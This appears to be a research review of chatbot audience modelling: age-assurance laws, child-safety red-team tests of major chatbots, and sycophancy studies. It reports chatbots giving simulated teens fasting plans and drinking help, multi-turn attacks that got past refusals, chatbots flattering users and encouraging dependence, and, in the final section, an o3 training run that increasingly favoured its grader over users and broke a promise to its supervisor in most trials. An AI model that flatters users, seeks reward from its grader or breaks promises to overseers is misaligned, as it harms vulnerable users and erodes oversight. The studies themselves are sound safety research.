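From 1 July 2027, a California law will require operators of companion chatbots to turn off, by default, the use of children's earlier conversations in later ones, and only a parent will be able to turn it back on (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds if the operator has effective safeguards. Governor Newsom signed the law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect its broad definition of companion chatbots to include some general-purpose chatbots.

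The law's definition of memory leaves out information "necessary to ensure the child's safety", so a chatbot could apparently keep a record that a girl has an eating disorder. It is less clear whether the chatbot could keep a remark about a skipped lunch, which looks trivial until it is read alongside two others.

### Age signals from devices and app stores

An age signal from a phone or computer reaches the chatbot before the user has typed anything. California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) will require operating systems to ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account and to pass one of four age brackets to apps: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. As of late November 2026, the act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Alajaji, 2026, *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*).

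App developers must request the signal when a user downloads and launches the app. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023*, a developer who receives the signal is legally considered to have actual knowledge of the user's age range on every platform where the app is available, even if the developer ignores the signal. The developer could no longer argue that it didn't know a user was a child.

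The signal is only as accurate as the age somebody entered. It also describes the device's "primary user", a term from an amendment that the legislature passed in August 2026 (LegiScan's *California AB1856*, 2026). A ten-year-old using her mother's phone will therefore be identified to the chatbot as an adult.

Someone who opens the chatbot in a web browser may send no signal of their age. Eichen and Leong explain that Adam's Law then falls back on a stricter standard from the state's social media law. The regulations proposed under that law would accept facial analysis, government ID or a cryptographic proof of age, but not the user's own statement of their age. An operator can avoid determining ages by giving every user the protections meant for children.

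Other places have similar arrangements. Apple's system passes apps a user's age category and how it was established, and was due to cover new account holders in Utah from 6 May 2026 and in Louisiana from 1 July, according to Help Net Security's *Apple blocks 18+ app downloads in select markets*. Knowing the method helps because an ID check is much better evidence of age than a typed birthday. Texas requires app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. A district court had ruled the law unconstitutional, but an appeals court let it take effect and the US Supreme Court declined to block it in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026).

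Even a perfectly accurate age signal would not show whether a girl is cheerful or in despair, or whether she has anyone to talk to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that to detect suicidal thoughts, companies may have to monitor and analyse what users write.

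## What child-safety tests of chatbots show

Child-safety organisations test chatbots by opening accounts, posing as children and recording the answers. This is a form of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. The tests cover the whole product, including account settings, filters and alerts to parents, so they come closer than most academic studies to what a child would experience. But any part of the product could cause a bad answer, and an adult might have received the same one.

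The failures that testers have reported fall into five kinds, and not all of them are evidence about audience modelling.

| What went wrong | Steps that may have failed | Evidence about audience modelling? |
|---|---|---|
| The account records the user's age, and the answer is still unsuitable | Use, or the rule | Yes, if a good answer depends on age |
| The user states an age, and the safeguards for minors stay off | Use, by the product as a whole | Yes for the product, but little for the model |
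| The user only hints at an age, and the answer suits an adult | Inference or use | Yes, if the hints are strong enough |
| The chatbot helps with something it should refuse to anyone | The rule, or how well the model keeps to it | No |
| Signs of distress build up slowly, and the chatbot misses them | Inference or use | Yes, about the user's state of mind more than age |

### When the account records the age

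Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that campaigns for sensible use of digital media, tested ChatGPT in July and early August 2026, then repeated the tests after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August. Its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half after the launch. Most of the accounts were set up as belonging to 13- to 17-year-olds, so ChatGPT usually didn't have to infer that the user was a teenager.

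The main comparison uses 390 prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided beforehand that 201 of them called for a referral to outside help. Testers sent the prompts from accounts registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent.

| What the reply to these 201 prompts included | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
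| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT gave no referral for about 52 of the 201 prompts. The fall in referrals from 77% to 74% is about six prompts and may be chance. ChatGPT named a hotline for about 20 fewer prompts, but the change varied widely by topic. It named one in 63% of replies about depression before the launch and 3% afterwards, while for drugs and alcohol the figure rose from 4% to 58%. For suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%. The launch may not have caused these changes, because OpenAI could also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds.

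OpenAI said that the tests do not reflect how its safeguards work in practice. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports the company's claim that, in its own larger-scale data, the number of hotlines displayed to users under 18 rose over the same period. Both findings could be right, because that number can rise if more teenagers use the service or if ChatGPT now offers hotlines on topics where it used to leave them out. To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to publish how often a hotline appeared in the conversations that called for one.

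The missed referrals are weak evidence about whether ChatGPT takes age into account, because an adult who hears voices and hasn't slept for days needs a referral as much as a 13-year-old with the same symptoms. If ChatGPT missed the danger or followed a poor rule about referrals, it would fail to refer either one.

The wording of the replies is better evidence, since a 13-year-old needs simpler language than most adults. After the launch, replies were about half as long, which probably helps a frightened child. But on the same prompts, their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to nearly tenth, and a 13-year-old is usually in seventh or eighth grade. Testers also detected no difference between the answers to 13-year-olds and to 17-year-olds. That could be because OpenAI's principles for minors treat everyone from 13 to 17 as one group.

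ChatGPT also asked far fewer questions after the launch. The share of its replies to the 201 prompts that contained at least one question fell from almost all to 13%. The earlier questions were often safety checks, such as whether the user felt faint or had taken anything. Without asking, a chatbot has to rely on what the user happens to mention.

Some answers were good. In a conversation about disordered eating on a 13-year-old's account, ChatGPT refused to give a minimum number of calories. It identified a stopped period and near-fainting as signs of physical danger, and repeatedly advised the user to tell her mother and see a paediatrician. This response is close to the careful answer in the fasting example, although the same advice would suit an adult with those symptoms.

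ChatGPT did less well when the risk came from the chatbot itself. When testers described trouble with a stranger online or an aggressive brother, it reliably suggested a trusted adult. It rarely did so when they described a crush on ChatGPT or wanted to talk to it all night. When one tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT evidently could suggest an adult, and OpenAI's rules bar it from encouraging emotional dependence in teenagers, so it seems to have failed to apply what it knew.

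In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one. But the testers used teenagers' accounts in both rounds of testing, and OpenAI already had protections for minors before the August launch. The comparison therefore shows how much the launch changed ChatGPT for teenagers, but it can't show how differently ChatGPT treats teenagers and adults.

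### Alerts that did not arrive

When OpenAI's systems flag a teenager's conversation as high-risk, the company aims to alert a linked parent within an hour. To find out what triggers an alert, Common Sense Media opened more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent. Testers played four teenagers: one with suicidal thoughts, one who harmed herself and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All contained explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

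Parent accounts received four alerts during the rest of the testing. Two concerned an account that had sent 990 prompts over several weeks, 541 of which called for a referral. One of these alerts arrived three hours after the first disclosure of a crisis, and the other arrived three days after it. The other two alerts came after the launch and concerned an account that had sent 450 prompts. Each arrived within an hour of the testing on its topic. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a disclosure is.

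OpenAI replied that two accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. In ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company says most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active. Common Sense Media checked its records and found that some of the new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, so the delay can't explain every missing alert.

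The conclusion about history is still uncertain. The accounts that produced alerts had a history of sensitive topics, but they had also been linked for longer and had sent far more messages. To separate these explanations, testers could link an account, use it only for homework for two weeks, and then hold one explicit conversation. Common Sense Media worries about this kind of teenager, who mentions a crisis for the first time after months of ordinary use.

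If history does matter that much, the rule is a poor one. Waiting for more evidence makes sense when a girl has only mentioned skipping lunch, but a girl who asks for help planning her death has already given very strong evidence.

When the tester playing a 13-year-old asked for help in hurting herself, ChatGPT redirected her, but no alert went out. Systems separate from the model send the alerts, so a missing alert doesn't show that the model failed to understand the user.

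### When the age does not get through

Common Sense Media also registered several ChatGPT accounts to 19-year-olds and had testers use them as young teenagers would. Over seven days, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, about puberty, locker combinations, summer camp and middle-school homework. They also said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT accepted this in its replies, but the accounts stayed in the adult version throughout. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), written from inside the testing institute, quotes one reply: "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing."

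The model inferred from the cue that the user was a child, and to some extent used that inference in what it wrote. But the system that decides which version of ChatGPT an account gets did not act on it. Training the model to recognise children better would not have helped, because it had already recognised this child.

According to Fried, OpenAI says that its age prediction can take up to two weeks. The test stopped halfway through that period, so the accounts might still have switched to the teen version later. OpenAI also says that users get some extra content protections while they wait, though weaker than those in the teen version. The testers saw no sign of them. Even if OpenAI's description is accurate, a child who gave a false birth date can use a less protected version for a week or more after telling ChatGPT her real age.

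A user's age can also fail to reach the model. In Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), researchers and psychiatrists from Stanford's Brainstorm Lab tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teen accounts where the companies offered them. ChatGPT, then running GPT-5, remembered that the user was a teenager and adjusted its advice. The other three replied that they did not have the user's age, even when the tester had given it at registration.

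If those models never received the user's age, they failed because they lacked that information, and the company could fix this by passing on the age it has on file. However, a chatbot's statement that it doesn't know the user's age is weak evidence that it never received it, since the company may have instructed it not to discuss the matter. Claude is a special case because it has no version for minors.

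### Hints of age, and answers with no age attached

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. Researchers opened three accounts posing as 13-year-olds: Bridget, who was depressed and suicidal; Sophie, who was fixated on losing weight; and Brad, who wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. Each conversation followed a list of 20 prompts. When ChatGPT refused, the researchers tried again, saying, for example, that the request was for a presentation or for a friend.

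Sophie resembles the girl in the fasting example. *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that ChatGPT gave her what that girl should not get, an extreme fasting plan and a list of appetite-suppressing drugs. When Brad asked how to get drunk quickly and added, "I'm 50kg and a boy," ChatGPT helped him, apparently ignoring both this hint about his age and the birth date on the account. OpenAI did not directly address the findings, but said it was working on "getting these kinds of scenarios right" and on detecting signs of distress better.

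Brad's remark is a fairly good cue that he is a child, because few grown men weigh 50 kilograms and call themselves boys. We can't tell from the answer alone whether the model missed the cue or recognised a boy and helped him anyway. We also don't know whether the model received the birth date.

The Center's best-known figure, that 53% of ChatGPT's answers were harmful, comes from prompts sent through the API, the interface that software developers use, rather than from these accounts. The researchers sent the same 60 prompts 20 times each and judged 638 of the 1,200 answers harmful. The requests carried no account age. Only one prompt gives an age, and eight others mention school, parents or being underage. The figure therefore measures how often the model gave harmful answers to an unknown person rather than to a 13-year-old.

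Whether an answer was harmful depended largely on the wording of the request, as one would expect when the model has almost no other information. For 24 of the 60 prompts, none of the 20 answers was harmful. Of the 720 answers to the other 36 prompts, 638 (about 89%) were harmful.

On the teenagers' accounts, 45 of the 60 prompts led to a harmful answer. The researchers rephrased refused requests on those accounts but not through the API, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT treated children worse than strangers. The Center suggests that the consumer version may also have had hidden instructions that made it more compliant.

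Some of the 60 prompts are about methods of suicide, which a chatbot should refuse to give anyone. Others, such as how much alcohol it takes to get drunk or which drugs have a calming effect, have a reasonable answer for an adult. Only the second kind can show whether ChatGPT adjusts its answer for a child, but a single rate for all 60 combines both kinds.

### Help that nobody should get

The Center ran another test in 2026, in which researchers used accounts registered to 13-year-olds to seek help planning violence on ten platforms. Eight of the platforms regularly helped (summarised in Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026, *Online Harms AI Audit*). That is a serious safety failure, but it isn't evidence about how well chatbots judge who they are talking to. A chatbot should refuse to help a user of any age plan an attack, so it doesn't need to know anything about the user to give the right answer.

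Most of the audit by Steel and colleagues, published in June 2026, measures the same sort of failure. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI against six kinds of harm named in a Canadian bill, including inducing a child to self-harm, bullying children and aiding terrorism. In each conversation, a language model started with a harmless cover story and pressed towards the harmful request over as many as 20 turns. Another model judged that the chatbot had complied in full in 145 of 420 conversations, or 35%.

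In their consumer versions, Gemini complied 67% of the time and ChatGPT 38%, compared with about 7% for Claude and 5% for Meta AI. Steel and colleagues point out that they simulated a determined user who knows some ways around a refusal, rather than someone who simply asks. The results show how well each product follows a rule under pressure, but not whether it would have recognised a child.

Even a very good score can be weak evidence of good judgement. Meta AI's filter blocked 87% of the conversations, mostly at the harmless opening message. A product that blocks people before they ask for anything harmful will look safe in a test that contains only attacks.

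The audit also shows that a single test can mislead. The researchers repeated each attack up to three times, and in 27% of cases it succeeded on some attempts but not others. When Google released a new Gemini model partway through, the researchers ran the whole set again. Attacks involving self-harm succeeded in 10 of 12 conversations with the old model and 4 of 12 with the new one, while successful attacks involving bullying rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. Changes this large from one release make it harder to attribute the differences in ChatGPT's answers before and after August to the teen version.

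### Distress that builds up slowly

The Stanford psychiatrists who helped test the four chatbots in 2025 wrote scenarios based on how their own patients talk. Teenagers seldom announce that they are ill. They mention one symptom, change the subject and mention another later. When testers clearly mentioned suicide or self-harm in a single message, all four chatbots generally took it seriously and offered a crisis line. They did much worse in longer conversations where testers revealed similar problems gradually.

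In one scenario, a tester who had described symptoms of psychosis told Gemini about a new tool that could predict the future. Gemini responded enthusiastically and asked how the tool worked. ChatGPT treated another tester's imagined relationship with a celebrity as ordinary heartbreak, despite signs of hallucinations and paranoia.

Claude and Meta AI received the same message from a tester who was overwhelmed at school and wanted to leave for a semester. Claude connected the plan with other impulsive decisions the tester had mentioned, said the pattern was worrying, and urged the tester to talk to a counsellor or parent. Meta AI called the semester "a manageable break" and soon asked where the user would go first. Claude wasn't consistently better, and it treated another tester's pain after eating mainly as a digestive problem. But its reply about leaving school shows that a model available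 in 2025 could connect scattered cues.

In some cases, a chatbot inferred that the user might be at risk, then dropped the inference. When a tester told Meta AI about sometimes throwing up after meals, it replied that this can be a sign of disordered eating. The tester then said it was only an upset stomach, and Meta AI accepted this. In the 2026 tests of ChatGPT, a tester described three days without sleep and hearing voices, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT recommended talking to an adult, but it also said it had removed the disclosures from its memory, even though it might have needed them in the next conversation.

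The Canadian audit suggests that chatbots mostly react to danger early or not at all. A crisis line or similar resource appeared in 49 of its 84 conversations about self-harm. It appeared by the second turn in half of those 49, and by the fourth in 86%. A chatbot that hadn't offered help by then rarely did so later, although the requests kept getting more dangerous. The escalation was deliberate, however, and a teenager whose troubles emerge gradually may not sound like that.

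This is the most direct evidence about audience modelling in the child-safety tests, because the right answer depends on what the chatbot has inferred about the person. But the psychiatrists knew which illness each script described, so the signs looked clearer to them than they would to someone who read the conversation without knowing the diagnosis. Plenty of healthy teenagers want a break from school, and a chatbot that judged all of them to be ill would have passed these scenarios. Including conversations with healthy teenagers who say similar things would expose this error.

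The chatbots often gave accurate general information about depression or anxiety, but could not judge how it applied to the teenager they were talking to. Common Sense Media also argues that because chatbots are good at homework, teenagers and parents may assume they are just as reliable on mental health. Strong knowledge of the world would then be a danger in itself when a chatbot misjudges the user. The argument is plausible, but the researchers tested chatbots and not teenagers, so they didn't measure whether help with homework raises trust in other advice.

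### What an adult comparison would add

In all these tests, adults or software played the children. An adult imitating a 13-year-old may give clearer cues to age than a real 13-year-old would, or the wrong cues. Experts also chose the scenarios because they were difficult or dangerous. ChatGPT's 26% rate of missed referrals applies to those 201 prompts, and the rate for teenagers could be higher or lower. Some findings rest on very few accounts, such as the Center's three. Common Sense Media did not calculate how closely its raters agreed. It also receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News, though its verdict on ChatGPT was harsh.

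Testers almost never send the same messages while posing as an adult, which is the biggest gap in these tests for studying audience modelling. Suppose they have 100 questions that should get a careful answer when a child asks and a direct one when a healthy adult does. Here are invented results for four chatbots.

| Chatbot | Careful answers to a 13-year-old's account | Careful answers to a 40-year-old's account |
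|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 |
| B | 90 | 20 |
| C | 40 | 40 |
| D | 40 | 10 |

A test that uses only children's accounts gives A and B the same high score, but A is careful with everyone, and only B adjusts for the user's age. The same test gives C and D the same low score. C ignores age, so its developers need to find out whether the age reaches the model and why it has no effect. D responds to age, but its developers need to make the response stronger.

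The comparison would also help to explain the missed referrals. If ChatGPT referred adults 74% of the time on the same 201 prompts, the problem would be how it recognises a crisis or its rule about referrals, not age. If it referred adults 95% of the time, something about the teen version would be making the answers worse. Common Sense Media had accounts registered to 19-year-olds, but its testers wrote like children on them to test age prediction.

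To test fairly how a product responds to the age on an account, testers have to change only that age and send identical messages at about the same time to the same version of the product, repeating them several times. This test doesn't show whether the model can recognise a child from her words. To find that out, testers would have to keep the account the same and change the hints in the messages, for instance by replacing a remark about school lunch with one about lunch at the office.

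## What sycophancy shows about modelling the user

Researchers who study sycophancy already make the comparison that the child-safety tests lack. *Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. To measure it, researchers ask a model the same question twice and change only what the message reveals about the user, usually an opinion rather than an age. They also check whether the model can answer the question, so they can tell a gap in its world knowledge from a mistake in how it treats the user.

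### The standard test

Suppose researchers ask a model 100 trivia questions in neutral words, and it gets 80 right. They ask again, but with each question they mention a wrong answer and say the user thinks it's right but isn't sure. Now the model gets 53 right. Its world knowledge is intact, since it has just correctly answered at least 27 of the questions it now gets wrong, but a remark about what the user believes has overridden that knowledge.

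These accuracies are invented, but the drop is as large as the biggest one in a 2023 study by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* tested five assistants of the time, and Llama 2 had the biggest drop. In another test, the researchers checked that each assistant knew who wrote 15 famous poems, then asked it to analyse the poems under the wrong poets' names. The assistants often went along with the mistake, for example by treating John Donne's "Song" as Sylvia Plath's.

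A user's opinion is some evidence, so a model that is unsure of its answer has reason to move towards the user's. If that is why models give way, they should give up shaky answers more readily than firm ones. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text largely did not drop a stated answer because the user objected, but every model with later training did. When the objection named an alternative, most of the models with later training gave up firm answers as often as shaky ones.

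Some models also change their answers even when nobody objects. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted a moral verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it, then sent either an objection or a neutral message. An early version of the open model OLMo-3 7B abandoned the verdict 46% of the time after the neutral message. If it abandoned the verdict 60% of the time after an objection, only 14 percentage points would be due to the objection.

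Later models still change their answers under pressure from users. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, while insisting on something false changed 15% to 34%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave in to false claims in 18% of trials.

### Approval and interests

One explanation for sycophancy is that the model represents its users poorly. If it can't infer who is asking or what they need, agreement is a safe default because few people complain about it. Such a model would agree about equally with everyone, and giving it accurate information about a user would improve its answers.

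The model could also be following the user closely and using whatever it learns about them to win their approval. It would then agree more as it learned more, and its answers would match users' views best where it had inferred those views correctly.

A user's approval of an answer is how much they like it, which can differ from how well it serves their interests. The values in the fasting table measure interests. If users rated the answers instead, the girl with the eating disorder might give the full facts 10 and the careful answer 2, because she came for numbers. The healthy man might give them 10 and 7. If *p* is the chance that the girl is asking, the expected rating is 10 for the full facts and 7 − 5*p* for the careful answer.

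A system that maximises ratings therefore gives the full facts whatever *p* is. Its preference for them grows from 3 points when it is certain that the man is asking to 8 points when it is certain that the girl is, so better inference about who is asking would not help her. By contrast, a system that valued her interests but had failed to recognise her would give the careful answer as soon as someone told it who she was.

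### Training on what users like

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

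The people who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Short-term feedback such as a click records whether the user approved of an answer when reading it, but not what they did with it afterwards.

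GPT-4o probably did not lose the ability to judge its users in one update. Before the rollback, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce much of the harm, which also suggests a change in the model's objective. However, the company published no measurement of how well the new prompt worked. It also says that several changes may have contributed to the sycophancy, and that memory of past conversations made it worse in some cases.

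In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how what users approve of can differ from what is in their interests. They found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical chatbot. After eight turns, those who had talked to the sycophantic one felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 participants read replies about imagined conflicts.

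Participants trusted the sycophantic models more and were more eager to use them again. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that these models were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict. Making the replies warmer or more neutral in tone did not significantly change how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends.

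The experiments compared the two kinds of reply with each other, so some of the difference may come from critical replies making people more apologetic. They also measured people's intentions rather than their actions. In the live chats, some participants may have been in the right. Even so, a company that trained on these participants' ratings would have rewarded the model that left them less willing to repair a relationship.

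Some raters favour agreement more than others do. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons between answers and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though no single feature changed the odds by much. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of such comparisons and distinguished between warranted and unwarranted agreement.

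In the collection that Sharma and colleagues used, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. Much of this preference was for agreeing with true claims. When a moral claim was wrong, the more agreeable answer had a 23-point advantage in Chatbot Arena, an open website where users vote on answers, but a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment, a collection built to study the values of people in five countries. So a model can learn to flatter when users are asked which answer they like, but ratings don't necessarily have this effect.

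### Siding with whoever tells the story

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for sycophancy in questions that have no factual answer. It used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. For 1,591 conflicts in which readers had sided with the writer, GPT-4o rewrote the story from the other person's point of view. A model then gave a verdict on each version.

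On average, 11 models cleared both narrators of blame in 48% of conflicts. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for the small Llama 3 8B. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a small audit of the test, found less of this behaviour in DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers.

A model could produce these results without knowing much about anyone, by being lenient towards whoever was telling the story. If it cleared 70% of narrators at random, it would clear both sides in 49% of conflicts (0.7 × 0.7), which is close to the average. The test shows that many models' verdicts are unreliable as moral advice, but it can't distinguish close attention to the user from a habit of agreeing.

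Cheng and colleagues also compared the models with people on 3,027 requests for advice. The models validated the user's feelings in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people, and avoided giving direct guidance in 84%, compared with 21% for people. *FIGS* (2026) objects that this scoring counts warmth as sycophancy. Replies written to be deliberately cold passed the *ELEPHANT* scorers, although most of them failed a separate check for suitable validation. A good answer to a frightened fifteen-year-old includes some warmth, so a high validation score does not by itself show that a model has neglected her interests.

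### What more information about the user does

If models agree with users because they know too little about them, giving the models past conversations should reduce this. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* with 38 students, who each sent a chatbot about 90 queries over two weeks. The researchers then gave several models no information about a student, the student's conversations, or a short memory profile drawn from those conversations, and asked the models to judge conflicts from Reddit.

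The memory profiles raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, so knowing more about a user doesn't have to make a model more agreeable. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable when it received invented conversations unrelated to the student, an increase that can't come from tracking the student.

A second task gives the clearest evidence of close tracking. Two models explained political topics to the students, who rated how far each explanation reflected their own views. The explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model had inferred those views correctly from the conversations. The shift was about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A model that agreed by default would not show this pattern, because the students had not stated an opinion when they asked. The study is small,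 though, and explaining politics in terms familiar to a reader may serve that reader well. The researchers say that whether such mirroring is excessive depends on one's values.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with 3,298 messages written for invented users. Each message contained a claim that the researchers had already assessed, and they counted a reply as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Placing a profile of the matching user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. A conversation with a different invented user also raised the rate, while a long analytical text slightly lowered it.

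Both explanations seem partly right. Models agree more when they have the user's details, and some also agree more when they have someone else's. A personal conversation may make a model more accommodating even if it reveals nothing true about the user.

### What models assume their users want

In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe the person behind a message and to score, from 0 to 1, how much that person was seeking things such as validation, emotional support or information. For messages from tests of social sycophancy, the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions was "seeking validation". The higher a model scored the user's wish for emotional support, the more validating its reply tended to be (correlation 0.62).

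The researchers then trained probes on these scores and used them to steer two Llama models, much as others had steered a model to assume its user was older or younger. Steering a model away from assuming that the user wanted support or validation made its replies less validating, with little loss of quality. The same method had only weak effects on trivia questions. Reassuring someone about a quarrel and agreeing with them on a factual error may therefore have different causes, even though both count as sycophancy.

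These assumptions may not match what people want from a chatbot. The researchers asked one group what support they would expect if they asked an AI system a question, and another group what the writer of the same question wanted from other people. For questions that hinted at a wish for reassurance, 58% of the first group chose emotional support or encouragement, compared with 94% of the second. For the Reddit conflicts, the figures were 54% and 68%. A model trained on conversations between people may therefore overestimate how often its users want comfort.

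The comparison is slightly uneven because one group imagined themselves asking and the other judged a stranger. A further test, in which both groups judged what a writer wanted, gave a result in the same direction. Still, more than half of the AI group expected support, so a model that assumes a user wants comfort would be right more often than wrong. Its mistake would be to treat everyone like the majority, as a system does when it answers the fasting question only for healthy adults.

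Training can change what a model assumes about its user. *Social Priors* (2026) trained copies of a model on different descriptions of the people who use AI. The original assumed that the user was seeking validation in 27% of cases, and the copies assumed this in 10% to 17%. In the copy trained on descriptions of antisocial users, assuming that the user wanted emotional support was no longer linked to writing a validating reply. Correcting one assumption would therefore not stop every model from being sycophantic.

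### Answers to people in distress

Signs of distress change models' answers. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that when users revealed their emotional state, models often avoided giving an evaluation and instead rephrased what the user had said or changed the subject. Such replies can sound thoughtful while leaving out criticism that the user needs.

*Adaptive Capitulation* describes 900 sessions in which a user in distress asked for something specific. All the sessions began with the same two messages, in which a thirty-year-old said that the day had felt like dying and that everyone treated people of that age as past their prime. The third message asked for a luxury item that would impress people, a way to meet someone famous, or a way to lose weight, possibly through appetite suppressants or surgery. In each case the user hoped this would stop others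 from looking down on them.

Each model answered each version 100 times. In the table, the first number is how many replies told the user that getting what they asked for would not solve the problem. The second is how many replies supported the plan or helped with it.

| Request | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT 5.4 | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxury item | 100 / 0 | 86 / 74 | 98 / 98 |
| Famous partner | 83 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98 |
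| Weight loss | 96 / 0 | 96 / 100 | 90 / 100 |

GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.1 nearly always told the user that the plan would not bring respect, and usually helped with it in the same reply. On weight loss, GPT 5.4 gave calorie targets and meal plans, and also warned about tying one's worth to one's looks. This differs from ordinary sycophancy because the models openly disagreed with the user's belief, so a test that measures only agreement would miss it. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found a related problem in an audit of several generations of Gemini, where about 19% of replies gave an acceptable verdict but still scored high for sycophancy.

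The 900 sessions are many repetitions of three scripts on three models. All three scripts contained the same distress, so the results don't show whether the models would have given a cheerful user the same help. Claude's zero in every row isn't clearly the best result, because Claude gave no medical guidance on weight loss. That protects someone in a crisis but may leave an adult with a legitimate health question without help. *Adaptive Capitulation* itself criticises that policy for treating the user's goal as wholly illegitimate.

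### The grader as an audience

In reinforcement learning, a model's audience also includes the *grader*, the person or program that scores its answers. The model learns from these scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn to follow the grader's wishes when these conflict with what users or developers want.

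Ordinary answers can't settle this, because a good grader and a user often want the same thing. The researchers therefore trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents claimed that the grader preferred a certain way of writing code and that users preferred the opposite. For another copy, they reversed the two preferences. The researchers then compared how often each copy wrote code in that style:

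gap = rate when the grader favours the style − rate when users favour it

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers averaged an odds-based version of this measure over 14 sets of coding tasks and three features of style.

They applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Over these stages, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set users against the leadership, the results changed comparatively little. Later training had made the model more responsive to the grader in particular rather than to everyone's wishes.

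In another task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its work only by breaking the promise. The late version broke it 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when those preferences were reversed. The early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

These were coding tasks, and the "users" were programmers in general, not a person with a history and an illness. The tested versions were not the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might reason about graders in such tasks but, in ordinary chat, rely on what pleases users. Still, the late version could clearly represent what an audience wanted and change its behaviour to match, and training had directed that ability towards whoever assigned the score.

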